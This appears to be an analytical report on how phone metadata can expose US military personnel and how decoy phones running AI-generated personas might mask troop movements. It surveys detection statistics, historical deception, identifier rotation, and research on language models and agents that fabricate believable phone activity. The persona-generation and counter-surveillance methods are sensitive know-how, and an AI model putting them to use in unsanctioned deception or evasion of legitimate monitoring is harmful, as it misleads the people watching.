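Zaidan's score reflects a problem with any search for a small group in a large population. Suppose a country has 10 million phones, 1,000 of which belong to US personnel. A detector that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 would flag 900 phones correctly and 9,999 incorrectly, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

With the same catch rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate below about 0.009%, or one phone in 11,000, for at least half of its flags to be right. Running it every day may not help much, because the same unusual people, such as night-shift nurses, taxi drivers and journalists, will set it off each time.

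An analyst can reduce false matches by adding a second check or searching fewer phones. The second check in the table is assumed to confirm 90% of the real targets and wrongly confirm 1% of the others. In the last row, the analyst searches only phones with American SIMs, which are assumed to number 20,000 and include all 1,000 targets.

| Search | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
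|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million phones | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| All phones, with a second check | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| American SIMs only | 900 | 19 | 98% |

Narrowing the search works best here and doesn't require a better detector. A mobile network operator can easily narrow it by home country, which a roaming phone's identifier shows. US personnel abroad therefore can't count on many false alarms to protect them unless they use local SIMs, which would put them back among the 10 million.

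The journalists who carried out the investigation in Germany also avoided the problem. They knew where the bases were and looked there, so they did not have to pick out devices by their behaviour. The 12,313 devices they found made up about 0.1% of the sample. Some must have belonged to German staff, contractors and neighbours, but that matters less when studying a base than when looking for one person.

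How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Checking 10,899 flags for an hour each would take one analyst more than five years, but a large agency could do it in a few weeks. If the flags were used to target missiles, an 8% success rate would mean killing mostly the wrong people, although some attackers might accept that.

### What is known about AI in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that adversaries use AI on phone metadata is weaker than the evidence that they collect it. Stokes told the Senate that automated investigation already happens, but gave no example of a specific country's system. Sherman's testimony cites a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that US officials feared China would use AI to find patterns in the data it had stolen from US targets. Sherman's examples for Russia are investments in AI and facial recognition on surveillance cameras, not analysis of phone records.

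The clearest recent example of AI in this area comes from MizarVision, a Chinese company, and does not seem to involve phones. When the Iran war began, the company advertised that it could reveal US military movements. It used AI to combine Western and Chinese data into a catalogue of activity at US bases, including the positions of aircraft and missile defences, according to a Washington Post report that Sherman quotes. Sherman classes this as open-source information, separate from the commercial location data in Central Command's threat reports.

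China, at least, probably uses AI on phone data. The NSA was testing machine learning on phone metadata more than a decade ago, with methods that any competent programmer can now run on free software. China also has the data, the computing power and experience of mass surveillance at home. Intelligence services have no reason to reveal such a system, which would explain the lack of public proof.

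AI could help most with the second check. Following up a flag means finding out who lives at an address, whether the phone's other stops make sense for a nurse or a taxi driver, and whether the probable owner has posted photographs in uniform. People used to do this research, which limited how many flags an agency could pursue. AI agents can now do much of it. If an agency gave them all 10,899 flags, it could use a detector that raises many false alarms.

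Analysts could also check camera footage. Sherman cites a former CIA officer's warning, reported by The Washington Post in 2025, that an intelligence service such as China's could use AI to search stored footage from across the country and discover, months later, that one of its officials had met a CIA officer. Analysts could search stored phone records in the same way. Movements that drew no attention at the time could become evidence once an analyst learned whose phone it was or got better software.

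## Why imitate phone activity instead of switching phones off?

Switching a phone off hides where its user goes next, but an adversary who notices the unexpected silence can infer that something is about to happen. The decoy phone solicitation, as Military Times quotes it, lists "periods of inactivity" among the clues that reveal sensitive facilities. Imitating phone activity makes sense if an adversary could learn something important from the silence and no cheaper measure would prevent that.

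### A base that goes quiet

Suppose 200 soldiers on a base each have a phone, and each phone has a 90% chance of leaving a record with the local operator in any evening hour. The operator will see about 180 phones an hour. If the phones behave independently, the count will nearly always fall between 170 and 190. One evening, 30 of the soldiers leave on a mission.

| What happens to the phones | Phones seen at the base | What an analyst can learn |
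|---|---|---|
| The 30 soldiers take them, switched on | 153, plus 27 on the road together | When the soldiers left and where they are going |
| The 30 soldiers switch them off | 153 | That something is happening |
| The 30 soldiers leave them in the barracks, switched on | About 180 | Nothing from the count |
| All 200 phones are off, as on every other evening | 0 | Where the base is, perhaps, but not when it acts |
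| The 30 phones are off and 30 personas replace them | About 180 | Nothing, if the personas pass as real phones |

A drop from 180 to 153 is more than six standard deviations, so chance would almost never produce it. Real counts vary more than they would by chance alone, because a football match or a field exercise affects many phones at once, but an analyst could measure that variation from a few weeks of records. If the soldiers hand in their phones before the final briefing, the analyst may get several hours' warning.

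Leaving phones on in the barracks also keeps the count at 180, without personas. Another way to avoid giving a warning is to switch phones off routinely.

Michael Stokes of Ridgeline International recommended "normalized absence" to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The term presumably means imitating ordinary phone activity instead of switching phones off. Stokes said the aim is "not to vanish; it is to look normal".

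A commander could partly hide missions without new technology by also ordering phones off on random days without missions. Suppose the base runs missions on 2% of days and phones are always silent on those days. If phones also go silent by accident on 1% of other days, about two in three silent days are mission days. If the commander orders phones off on a random 20% of other days, only about one in eleven silent days is a mission day, but soldiers would be without their phones about one day in five.

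### Leaving phones behind

For a mission that lasts one night, leaving the phones switched on in the barracks may be the best option. It costs nothing and hides the soldiers' route, and apps keep producing background traffic even when no one is using the phones.

Leaving the phones behind works less well over several days, because they never move and nobody answers calls or replies to messages. Colleagues could carry the phones around, but a search for phones that travel together would find a dozen in one bag. Officials who visit a foreign city also usually need a phone there.

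### Bans and training

A ban works only if people obey it, and by Russia's account its soldiers at Makiivka did not. *Exclusive-US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (Stewart, 2026) reported that some deployed US personnel could soon have to hand in their phones. The immediate concern was videos shared online rather than metadata, after the top US commander in the region warned that such videos could help Iran target American bases. Many of the troops rely on their phones to tell their families that they are well, and a ban would make that harder. A ban that begins as tension rises would also cause a sudden drop in phone activity, which analysts look for.

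Training is less demanding, but may also achieve less. John Doyle, a former Special Forces sergeant who founded the privacy-focused phone carrier Cape, told the same Senate hearing that people's phone habits are "notoriously hard to alter". Doyle sells a technical alternative to training and Stokes's company sells training courses, so unsurprisingly they emphasised different remedies. Senator Joni Ernst cited a RAND survey in which about 72% of Defense Department personnel had received training on data brokers or their digital footprint. If that figure is roughly right, phone data from bases is still on sale even though most personnel have had some training.

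The quality of the training, which GAO found inconsistent, may explain part of this. Of 24 training documents that dealt with digital traces, 19 were about operations security, the discipline of keeping plans and activities from an enemy. The rest covered counterintelligence and the protection of people and bases. None of the 24 covered insider threats or the protection of weapons programmes. US Cyber Command could not produce evidence of any relevant training.

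The organisations did worse at assessing their own exposure. Only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had carried out all four kinds of security assessment the department requires. The Army, the Air Force and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had done one. The Navy and the Space Force had done none, and blamed a lack of resources. The other three could not show they had done any.

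GAO also found that nobody was clearly in charge. Three of the five offices it reviewed under the Secretary of Defense had issued relevant policies, but these dealt with narrow matters such as official social media accounts and the use of personal email for work. An official in the policy office said the problem belonged to the chief information officer, whose office said it belonged to the intelligence and security office. Officials believed they had limited authority over what personnel do outside an operational area, which would make it hard to regulate a soldier's own phone at home. The department agreed with 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

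According to TechNadu's *Adversaries Exploit US Troop Geolocation Data via Ad Profiles*, the department had no policy requiring troops in war zones to turn off location services on their personal phones.

### Changing the identifiers

Another approach lets people keep using their phones but makes the records harder to connect. *Improving Air Interface User Privacy in Mobile Telephony* (2015) proposed giving each subscriber several IMSIs, so that someone who captured one could follow the phone only until it switched to the next. The scheme needed no changes to phones or existing networks.

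Cape sells a service of this kind. Cape's *Product Feature* (2025) explains that each customer gets seven IMSIs a week from a shared pool, and the phone moves to a new one every 24 hours. Customers can switch at any time, for example before crossing a border. After a week the IMSIs go back into the pool for other customers, so the history of any one IMSI soon mixes the movements of many people.

Changing the IMSI daily should work well against an outsider who collects an IMSI and later uses it to send location queries over the signalling links, because the number will have moved to someone else. It works less well against the company that runs the cell towers. Cape acknowledges that this company has other information about the user, such as the handset's IMEI, which the daily change does not affect. Even without the IMEI, an analyst could notice that one Cape number disappeared from cell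 A at midnight and another appeared there a minute later, which is the kind of switch the NSA's CO-TRAVELER tools looked for.

The service also has practical limits. According to Cape's *Understanding & Using Identifier (IMSI) Rotation*, the feature works on iPhones and Google Pixels but not on Samsung or Motorola phones. Risky Business, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports a price of $99 a month, so 10,000 subscriptions would cost about $12 million a year without a discount. Doyle complained to the Senate that the Pentagon buys phone service under a ten-year contract by choosing the cheapest acceptable offer, without giving any credit for security.

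### Hiding the customer from the carrier

Schmitt and Raghavan (2020), in *Pretty Good Phone Privacy*, went further and designed a network on which every customer has the same IMSI. The network still has to know that a customer has paid, and the design handles this with single-use tokens:

1. The customer's phone generates random tokens, each valid for one period, such as an hour. It disguises them and sends them to the billing system with the payment.
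2. The billing system signs the tokens without seeing what they contain, and the phone removes the disguise.
3. The phone connects to the network with the shared IMSI and presents the token for that hour to a separate gateway.
4. The gateway checks the signature and opens the connection to the internet. It can tell that somebody paid, but not who.

The design also makes it harder to locate a phone by calling it and watching where the network pages it. Each phone gets its own random list of up to 16 neighbouring tracking areas, and the network pages it in all of them. In Schmitt and Raghavan's simulation of 50,000 users in Los Angeles County, an attacker could narrow a phone's location to a median area of 378 square kilometres in the ordinary network, but only to 9,585 square kilometres with lists of 16 areas. The extra paging reduced the number of users the network could serve. Dividing the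 county into 500 smaller tracking areas brought the load back to about normal and still left the attacker with 4,891 square kilometres to search.

To measure how well the shared IMSI hides a person, the paper uses the formula *d* = log₂ *S* / log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of users on the network and *S* is the number of users the target could be. A score of 0 means the attacker has identified the person, and 1 means the target could be anyone on the network. Base stations with any users had 223 on average, which gives a score of 0.50 against an attacker watching one station. If only 12 people near a base used the service, the score would fall to 0.23.

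The design doesn't stop apps from leaking a phone's location, and it provides only data, so customers must make calls through an app. The IMEI has to be handled separately, and rules on changing it differ between countries. Schmitt and Raghavan also did not believe the design could protect someone targeted by a government agency such as the NSA.

A shared or changing IMSI makes it harder to tell soldiers apart, but the operator can still count their phones, which is a further problem for military users that the formula doesn't capture. If 30 phones from an American privacy carrier gather at one building abroad and go silent together, the operator will see it. In principle, decoy phones could hide that pattern.

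### Separate networks

The military can withhold some records from a local operator by running part of the network itself. IT&E, a mobile operator on Guam, announced a partnership in which Cape runs its own core network, the part that authenticates phones and routes their traffic, over IT&E's towers. IT&E therefore holds less of the data that an intruder could steal from an operator's core, though its towers still handle the phones' signals. Cape also has a contract with the US Navy to test secure communications on the island.

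Within the US, Cape lets customers switch between two national networks, so each holds only part of a customer's trail. Cape's *Product Feature* (2026) claims this makes tracking harder even for someone with access to the networks. That is plausible if an intruder has access to only one network, but a group like Salt Typhoon, which broke into several companies, could reassemble the trail if it had access to both.

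A base could also have its own cell towers. The local operator would then see phones disappear at the gate, much as it would if soldiers switched them off. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could still detect the transmissions. The towers would also require the host country's cooperation, so this option won't help an official visiting a city with an unfriendly government.

### Limits on data sales

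Legal limits on data sales would require no action from soldiers, and they could make a large difference to the trade in commercial data, much of which US law leaves unrestricted. Sherman told the Senate that a research team had set up websites in the US and Singapore and bought sensitive data on thousands of active-duty service members for as little as 12 cents each. The sellers did almost nothing to check who was buying.

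In January 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule against selling bulk sensitive data to certain hostile countries and people connected with them. Pentagon officials told GAO that the rule does not restrict sales within the US or to foreign buyers without such connections, so an adversary could still buy data through a front company. The US communications regulator has also sought to fine AT&T and Verizon over customers' location data, and the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in its favor in June 2026, Bode reported in Techdirt.

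The armed services were late to disable advertising IDs on their devices. The Army has done so by default on its Android and Apple devices since at least February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026), and the Air Force did so on its Windows and Android devices between 23 and 27 July. Even so, location data from military sites remained on sale. Senator Wyden and Representative Harrigan (2026), who collected the services' replies, suggested three explanations: some devices still had the ID switched on, brokers could match the data in other ways, or all the data came from personal phones. They asked the department's inspector general to find out by searching location datasets the government had already bought.

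None of these measures affects a foreign operator's records, which are the solicitation's main concern. The measures are probably a better use of money than decoys against an adversary who buys advertising data, but they do little to protect a phone roaming in an unfriendly country.

### Silence and false traffic in 1941

As a precedent for fake signals, Military Times mentions Japan's use of decoy radio traffic in 1941 to convince US analysts that its fleet was at home while it sailed for Pearl Harbor. The history is more complicated, and in some ways it supports silence as much as imitation.

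The Japanese carriers left the Kuril Islands on 26 November under orders not to transmit, while stations in Japan sent false traffic to suggest that they were still in home waters. US Navy listeners relied heavily on traffic analysis because they could read little of Japan's main naval code. Listeners in the Philippines wrongly placed the main carriers in home waters, while those in Hawaii mistakenly suspected that at least some had gone to the Marshall Islands. In early December the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told Admiral Husband Kimmel that nobody knew where the main carriers were.

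The silence caused no alarm because it was normal. Kimmel later told Congress that the carriers' location had been uncertain on 134 days in the six months before the attack, though he was defending a damaged reputation and had reason to stress this. Earlier in 1941 the carriers had gone quiet while they stayed near Japan, so Layton had a harmless explanation for the silence.

Most historians of the subject reject the writer Robert Stinnett's claim, made in 2000, that US stations had picked up transmissions from the fleet at sea. Robert Hanyok, a former NSA historian, concluded that the fleet stayed silent and that silence and false traffic together misled the Americans. The effect of the false traffic is harder to judge, because the analysts already had a reason to think that quiet carriers were at home.

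### The army that did not exist

The Allies used radio deception on a larger scale in 1944. Before the Normandy landings they invented an army group in south-east England, supposedly under General George Patton, that seemed ready to invade near Calais. Signals units transmitted the radio traffic that its headquarters and divisions would have produced. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real landings on 6 June.

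Double agents probably contributed more to the deception's success than radio did. Roger Hesketh, an officer who worked on the deception and later compared it with captured German records, gave them most of the credit. Britain controlled Germany's spies in the country and used them to send a consistent false story. The Allies could also read many German messages, so they could check whether Germany believed it. The false radio traffic still supported the agents' reports, since an army group that never transmitted would have made them look suspicious.

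### Confirming what the enemy expects

Both deceptions reinforced what the enemy already thought likely. German commanders expected an invasion near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and the Americans had previously seen carriers go quiet while staying at home. US military doctrine calls this Magruder's principle, the idea that it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who marched a small force back and forth near Yorktown in 1862 to make it look larger. The Union commander, George McClellan, already believed the Confederates had far more men than they did, and stopped to prepare a siege.

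This suggests that decoy phones will be better at hiding a change than at creating a false target. If 30 phones have spent every evening at a base for months, an analyst expects them there tomorrow, and personas that continue the pattern give no reason to look closer. A new cluster of phones in an empty valley has no history, so the analyst would want other evidence, such as satellite images of vehicles and buildings.

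Doctrine also warns that deception becomes harder as the enemy gains sources that the deceiver doesn't control. Britain's control of the German spies largely solved this problem in 1944. An intelligence service today can compare phone records with street-camera footage, card payments and data from connected cars, none of which a decoy phone controls.

### Decoy command posts

Armies still use false radio signals on the battlefield. A headquarters transmits a lot, so an enemy can locate it with direction-finding equipment and shell it. US Army units have experimented with cheap transmitters that imitate a command post's emissions from other locations. If three decoys look the same as the real post, an enemy with one missile has a one in four chance of choosing the real one. The decoys help even if the enemy knows that some signals are false, and they may need to work for only a few hours.

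Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) wanted to see how well such tools perform against an opponent. On 26 May 2026 it invited companies, universities and research organisations to TE 26-4, an experiment scheduled for 14 to 18 September in Red Springs, North Carolina. The technologies it listed for hiding forces included "signature spoofing and deception", "novel digital signature management capabilities" and quieter weapons, while those for finding forces included spectrum analysers that use machine learning to classify signals. According to Liberty Alliance's event page, the plan was to pit the two groups against each other in a realistic scenario.

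That is a sensible way to test a decoy, because a developer's own detector may miss flaws that a rival would find. The experiment was due to end five days before the department began accepting decoy phone proposals. The public notices do not mention decoy phones or link the two projects. A five-day event would also be too short to test whether a persona can maintain a believable pattern of life for weeks.

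### From radio nets to phone networks

A phone persona is harder to make convincing than the false radio traffic of the 1940s was. Analysts then heard only part of the traffic, through static, from a few listening stations, and had to work out by hand who was transmitting. A phone network authenticates each phone and automatically logs its activity. Cape's account of its service mentions Malte Spitz, a German politician who went to court for the data an operator held on him and received 35,830 lines covering half a year, or about 200 a day. An operator can hold similar records for everyone it serves, so an analyst can compare a suspected persona with millions of real users.

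The records also last. Japan's fleet had to stay hidden for less than two weeks, and the attack was over before US analysts could review their mistakes. Personas that cover for one night's mission also need to fool analysts only briefly. If an analyst exposes them a month later, the mission will be safe, but the analyst will know what to look for next time and can search the old records for other missions that used the same trick. Personas that protect an embassy or a permanent headquarters would have to withstand that kind of search for years.

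## How could software imitate a phone user?

No design for the decoy phone's software is public, but researchers have published methods for most of what it would have to do. A company could use statistical models, which learn from real data how much activity to expect at each hour, and language models, which can invent a person and write out what that person does all day.

### From a character to a signal

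Software has to simulate a phone user at four levels. The most general is the persona, with a job, a home, habits and contacts. The software uses the persona to plan a schedule for the day, such as lunch near the office at 12:40. It uses the schedule to choose phone events, perhaps a text on the way to lunch and ten minutes of video during it. Each event causes network activity, such as a connection through a particular cell and a few megabytes of data. An analyst who has only an operator's metadata sees the network activity and call records and has to infer the rest.

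Most persona generators serve companies and social scientists. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes one that simulates customers of an online platform. A language model turns anonymised behaviour records into a profile. The profile contains guesses about the person's age, income and household; statistics on activity and spending; timing patterns; and a short written description. A decoy phone would mainly need the statistics and timing patterns.

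Good data for such profiles are scarce. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that the large existing datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct a realistic whole person. For example, a census may record someone's job and household, and a phone operator's records show when a phone connects, but few researchers can link the two. The makers of a decoy phone would also need data from the country where it will operate.

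### The Colorado decoys

In the closest published experiment to the decoy phone, Tschimben, Bates and colleagues placed three decoys at three locations on the University of Colorado Boulder campus and had them imitate the network activity of a military scenario (*Military Decoys for the Digital Age*, 2024). The researchers used campus Wi-Fi data as a stand-in for cellular data.

The work came out of GHOST, the 5G project that swapped real users' identifiers and usage patterns. According to NSF, GHOST also aimed to add "ghost users" to obscure real activity, and "false flag" traffic to make an analyst believe a real event was happening at a particular place. This is very close to the requirements in the decoy phone topic. The Department of Defense's research office helped fund the early work.

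The campus is convenient for studying crowds because it has more than 36,000 students and 16,000 staff, and its Wi-Fi system counts the devices connected in each building. *Weather of the Dorm WIFI Ecosystem at the University of Colorado Boulder* (2021) had already used these counts as a proxy for population. They showed students going to class, eating in the central cafeteria, returning to their dormitories and leaving for the autumn break.

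The decoy team explained its method more fully in an earlier paper, *Modeling and Generation of Realistic Network Activity*, presented in 2023. The team used counts from July 2019 to March 2020, when the pandemic emptied the campus, after the university had removed all identifying information. The counts arrived at irregular intervals, usually 3 to 12 minutes, with gaps of hours or days when reporting failed, so the team converted them to one count every ten minutes, or 144 a day.

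### Breaking a day into patterns

The team then applied nonnegative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks many days of counts down into a few daily patterns. Here is an invented library with two patterns and three days:

| Time | Pattern A | Pattern B | Monday (2A + B) | Friday (2A + ½B) | Saturday (½A + ½B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 13:00 | 50 | 10 | 110 | 105 | 30 |
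| 17:00 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| 21:00 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The software receives only the counts for the three days, and from these it has to find both the patterns and how much of each pattern makes up each day. It looks for *D* ≈ *WH*, where *D* holds the counts with one column per day, *W* holds the patterns and *H* holds the amounts. It starts from random numbers and adjusts *W* and *H* until the difference between *D* and *WH* stops shrinking.

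"Nonnegative" means that no number can be below zero. The number of phones in a library can't be negative, and the rule also stops one pattern from cancelling out another. The patterns therefore tend to resemble things people do, such as studying during the day (A) or in the evening (B).

Real data contain far more days than patterns, so the method compresses them heavily. A year of ten-minute counts contains 52,560 numbers. With four patterns, the number used in an earlier study of the campus library, the method needs only 576 numbers for the patterns and 1,460 for the daily amounts.

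To make the invented Saturday look like the Monday, decoys would have to add 1½A + ½B, or 30 devices at 09:00, 80 at 13:00, 55 at 17:00 and 20 at 21:00.

The method requires someone to choose the number of patterns in advance, and different choices give different answers. The software may also stop at a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists.

### What the decoys achieved

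In the 2023 paper, Tschimben and colleagues first tried this on recordings. They added a scaled-up weekday pattern to an ordinary Saturday at the library, then altered a whole week so the weekend looked like weekdays.

The team also ran a live test one Thursday afternoon on the quiet third floor of the aerospace building. A single small computer appeared as many connected devices in the university's Wi-Fi records, making the floor look much busier than on a typical Thursday. The team had not yet combined the two abilities and listed doing so as future work.

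The three decoys of 2024 combined them. The abstract of that paper says the models "can effectively be translated into real network activity" and so obscure real operations, but it doesn't report how often an observer or a detection program was fooled. The experiment is good evidence that software can produce a chosen amount of activity at a chosen place and time, but much weaker evidence that an analyst would believe the activity was real.

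Such a model also can't learn how individual users behave, because the Wi-Fi data contain only counts of devices. In the invented library, the model can calculate that 80 extra devices are needed at 13:00, but not whether the same 80 should return next Saturday or where they should spend the night. A phone operator keeps separate records for every subscriber, so it would notice if a decoy's movements were implausible from one day to the next.

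Unlike the campus decoys, the decoy phone will run only a few personas, and each needs a long, believable history. Matrix factorisation would be most useful for helping a planner decide how many personas a base needs at each hour. In principle it could also find patterns such as "working day" and "day at home" in a single phone's records over many days, but the Colorado data could not support that.

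A foreign phone network would be a harder setting in other ways too. The university cooperated with the researchers, and American students' daily routines are a poor guide to phone use in, say, Bahrain.

The team doesn't seem to have published another decoy experiment since, but it did plan a product. Keith Gremban, who led the project, told CU Boulder (2023) that the tools would be apps hidden on a phone, so that anyone who captured the phone would struggle to notice anything unusual. Federated Wireless, a company that builds and manages 5G networks, was helping to test prototypes on real cellular equipment. The project's $5 million grant ran until 31 August 2026, probably two days before the decoy phone topic appeared. Nothing public connects the project to the topic, but a bidder with access to GHOST's work would have a head start.

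### Language models that plan a day

A language model can supply a reason for a particular person to be somewhere, which the Wi-Fi counts lack. The usual method is to give the model a profile and ask for a diary. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a review of the field, describes MobAgent, a system that uses a large travel survey from Shenzhen, China. MobAgent first infers how people with similar profiles travel, using details such as age, income and occupation, and then writes a day of activities and trips for each person. *GTA* (2026) does something similar for Berlin. It fits its personas to census and travel survey data, and checks their schedules and choice of transport against the real distributions.

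A diary can sound convincing and still be wrong about how people move. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) tested this on two city simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim, in which language models control the residents. The study compared the simulations with a week of satellite positioning data from 3,337 people in greater Paris and ten days of phone records from 58,502 people in Shanghai. It simulated about 500 residents in each place, with the homes and workplaces of real people from the data.

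One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real distribution. If every simulated trip were 3 km too long, the distance would be 3 km. For Shanghai, they also compared a second group of 500 real people with the first to see how much two groups differ by chance.

| Distance from real data, Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim | Second group of real people |
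|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length | 8.73 km | 3.97 km | 0.48 km |
| Trip duration | 9.30 minutes | 19.30 minutes | 0.29 minutes |
| Time spent in one place | 4.79 hours | 36.39 hours | 0.26 hours |

In both simulators, residents made many short trips and few long ones, as real people do, and the mix of activities in AgentSociety's Paris was close to the real one. But too many residents alternated between two places, such as home and work, and a few hardly left home. In Paris, residents tended to visit the right areas, but the time when an area was busiest was often off by 3 to 12 hours.

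More elaborate characters did not help much. CitySim gives its residents personality traits, preferences and long-term goals, but its timing was less accurate than AgentSociety's. Santos and colleagues attribute this partly to the residents' hobbies. A resident might look for a bird-spotting site when an ordinary park would have done, and such searches prolonged decisions and kept residents at home longer.

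A simple formula also did better than a language model at choosing destinations. In AgentSociety, the language model picks a type of place and how far to look, and a "gravity" rule picks the destination. The rule gives each candidate a weight of *ρ*/*d*², where *ρ* is the density of suitable places at that distance and *d* is the distance. With equal density, a café 1 km away is nine times as likely to be chosen as one 3 km away. This method reproduced the city's most visited areas better than CitySim's, which relies more on the language model.

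Newer models would probably improve on these scores, since the test used Qwen-2.5-32B, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also had to rebuild CitySim from its published description because its code is secret. But some of the errors had nothing to do with the language model. For example, more than half of the 223,149 places on the Paris map were things like benches, bicycle parking and litter bins.

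Cost is not much of an obstacle. Santos and colleagues estimate that simulating 500 people for 7 to 10 days with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, would cost $130 to $200. That is a few cents per person per day, so simulating four personas on one device for a year would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

The data also suggest that a persona built for one city can't just be reused in another. People who often explore new places made up 27% of the Paris data and 17% of the Shanghai data, though some of that gap may come from differences in how the two datasets recorded movement.

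### From a diary to calls and texts

An operator records more than movement. In *SenWorld*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, simulated the phones as well. They wanted test data for phone assistants without using anyone's private records.

SenWorld put 16 personas through one day in Beijing. A "brain", which can be a language model or a set of rules, proposes each persona's next action. The simulator then checks whether the persona can do it and whether it is physically possible. If the brain proposes a trip to a restaurant that does not exist, the simulator rejects it and the persona stays put. When one persona calls another, the call goes through a shared directory to the other persona's phone, so the two phones' records agree.

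Consistency between call logs would matter for a decoy phone. A language model that simply writes the logs can easily include a call from Ana to Ben at 14:05 in Ana's log but omit it from Ben's.

Zhou and colleagues compared the generated records with data from real users using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The mix of record types scored 0.070 and the daily rhythm of calls and texts scored below 0.1, both close matches. The generated records were shorter than real ones.

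These scores describe a group of 16 personas over a single day. They don't show that any one persona would still look real after a month, as a decoy phone's persona would need to. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model may produce repetitive or implausible days even when the simulator blocks everything impossible.

*Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage* (2025), a case study in which GPT-4o generated phone usage logs, checked first whether the logs' format, order and timing were correct, and then whether the behaviour resembled that of real users, for instance in how long they kept an app open and when they slept. A log that shows an app in use before the phone is switched on fails the first check, while one that shows a user who never sleeps can pass it and still fail the second.

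### Letting an AI agent use the phone

A company could avoid modelling much of the network activity by running real apps, which would fetch their own data. An AI agent could open the apps, scroll and send messages.

AI agents have been able to operate phone apps for some time. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoDroid, which combines a language model with a record of how apps behave and can carry out tasks in arbitrary Android apps. Another system operates a phone from screenshots alone, using humanlike gestures. *OPeRA* (2025) lists several more, including AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-E and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a decoy phone is unlikely to be limited by its ability to operate apps.

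An agent that can operate a phone may still not use it like a person. *OPeRA* points out that developers mostly train agents to finish a task in the fewest and most direct steps, while real users take richer and less orderly paths. To choose a restaurant, an agent opens a map, picks one and closes the app, while a person may look at six, answer a message, watch a video and return to the map twenty minutes later. A network operator can't see which restaurants were viewed, but it might see shorter connections and less data than usual. Developers could reduce the difference by training agents on the recorded behaviour of real users, which *OPeRA* provides for online shopping.

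The language model could run on a server and write each persona's week in advance, which would avoid draining the device's battery. This advance planning would fit the "mission planning" software in the solicitation.

### Personalities for decoy computers

Computer security researchers simulated office workers before the Pentagon asked for personas on phones. Since 2018, Carnegie Mellon University's GHOSTS framework, which is unrelated to Colorado's GHOST, has simulated computer users for cyber training exercises. The simulated users behave partly at random, so trainees have ordinary-looking activity to search through.

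*Measuring the Effect of Induced Persona on Agenda Creation in Language-based Agents* (Newsham, Hyland and Prince, 2024) describes SANDMAN, a system from Lancaster University in Britain that borrows its categories of tasks from GHOSTS. SANDMAN's agents run on decoy computers and pretend to be employees, so that an intruder wastes time there while defenders watch. A language model plans each agent's day, and separate modules carry out the tasks in real programs such as Firefox and Microsoft Word. The modules can type at human speed and make typing mistakes.

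Each agent gets a personality from the five-factor model, which psychologists use to describe people by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Newsham and colleagues first checked that GPT-3.5-Turbo would adopt a personality by giving it a personality questionnaire with a maximum score of 5. It scored 4.67 for extraversion when told to be extraverted, 1.46 when told to be the opposite and 3.65 with no instruction.

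They then had it write 500 schedules for each of ten personalities, one high and one low for each trait, and another 500 with no personality. Every personality significantly changed the length of at least five tasks and the frequency of at least seven. Many of the changes made sense:

- Introverts planned 0.52 calls a day on average, compared with 0.99 for agents with no personality. Their meetings fell by about the same amount.
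- Conscientious agents planned work sessions of 85 minutes, compared with 64 minutes without a personality.

Other results are harder to explain by personality. Work sessions were longer on average with each of the ten personalities than with none, even for opposites such as high and low neuroticism (75 and 77 minutes). Simply mentioning any personality seems to have changed the schedules.

The schedules were also unnaturally regular. In the first trials, the model tended to keep tasks in the order the prompt listed them, and nearly all tasks except work lasted about an hour. Shuffling the list and adding a general instruction made the schedules more varied, but the order of the list still influenced them somewhat.

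The experiment measured only whether personalities made the schedules different. Nobody tested whether the personalities made the schedules believable, and Newsham and colleagues say tests with real observers are still needed. They also say their agents could not, among other things, change plans when something unexpected happened or work with one another. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably be better at both.

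### Two personas in one box

A hypothetical example can help show how much a personality would add on a phone. A member of a US team carries one device between a rented flat and an office. The device sends the signals of two personas, Ana and Ben, so they are always in the same place. Their reason for being together is that they are colleagues who share the flat.

Most of the research on simulated movement is less useful for a single device, because all the personas on it share one physical location. A language model can decide that Ben goes to the cinema, but somebody has to take the device there, and Ana's persona has to go too because it is on the same device.

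Ana is outgoing and Ben is reserved. An ordinary weekday might look like this:

| Time and place | Ana | Ben | What could generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:30, flat | Background app traffic | Background app traffic | The apps, with nobody using them |
| 06:30–08:15, flat | Reads messages at 06:50 | Reads the news at 07:25 | A usual waking time for each, varied at random |
| 08:20–08:45, on the road | Calls a friend for 8 minutes | Background app traffic | The carrier's route and Ana's rate of calls |
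| 09:00–17:30, office | 3 calls, 20 messages | No calls, 6 messages | A different rate for each persona |
| 18:10, flat | Cancels dinner by text; the friend calls five minutes later | Nothing | A rule for replies, or a language model |
| 18:20–23:15, flat | 2 calls, last use at 23:10 | Two hours of video, last use at 22:30 | Rates and typical session lengths |

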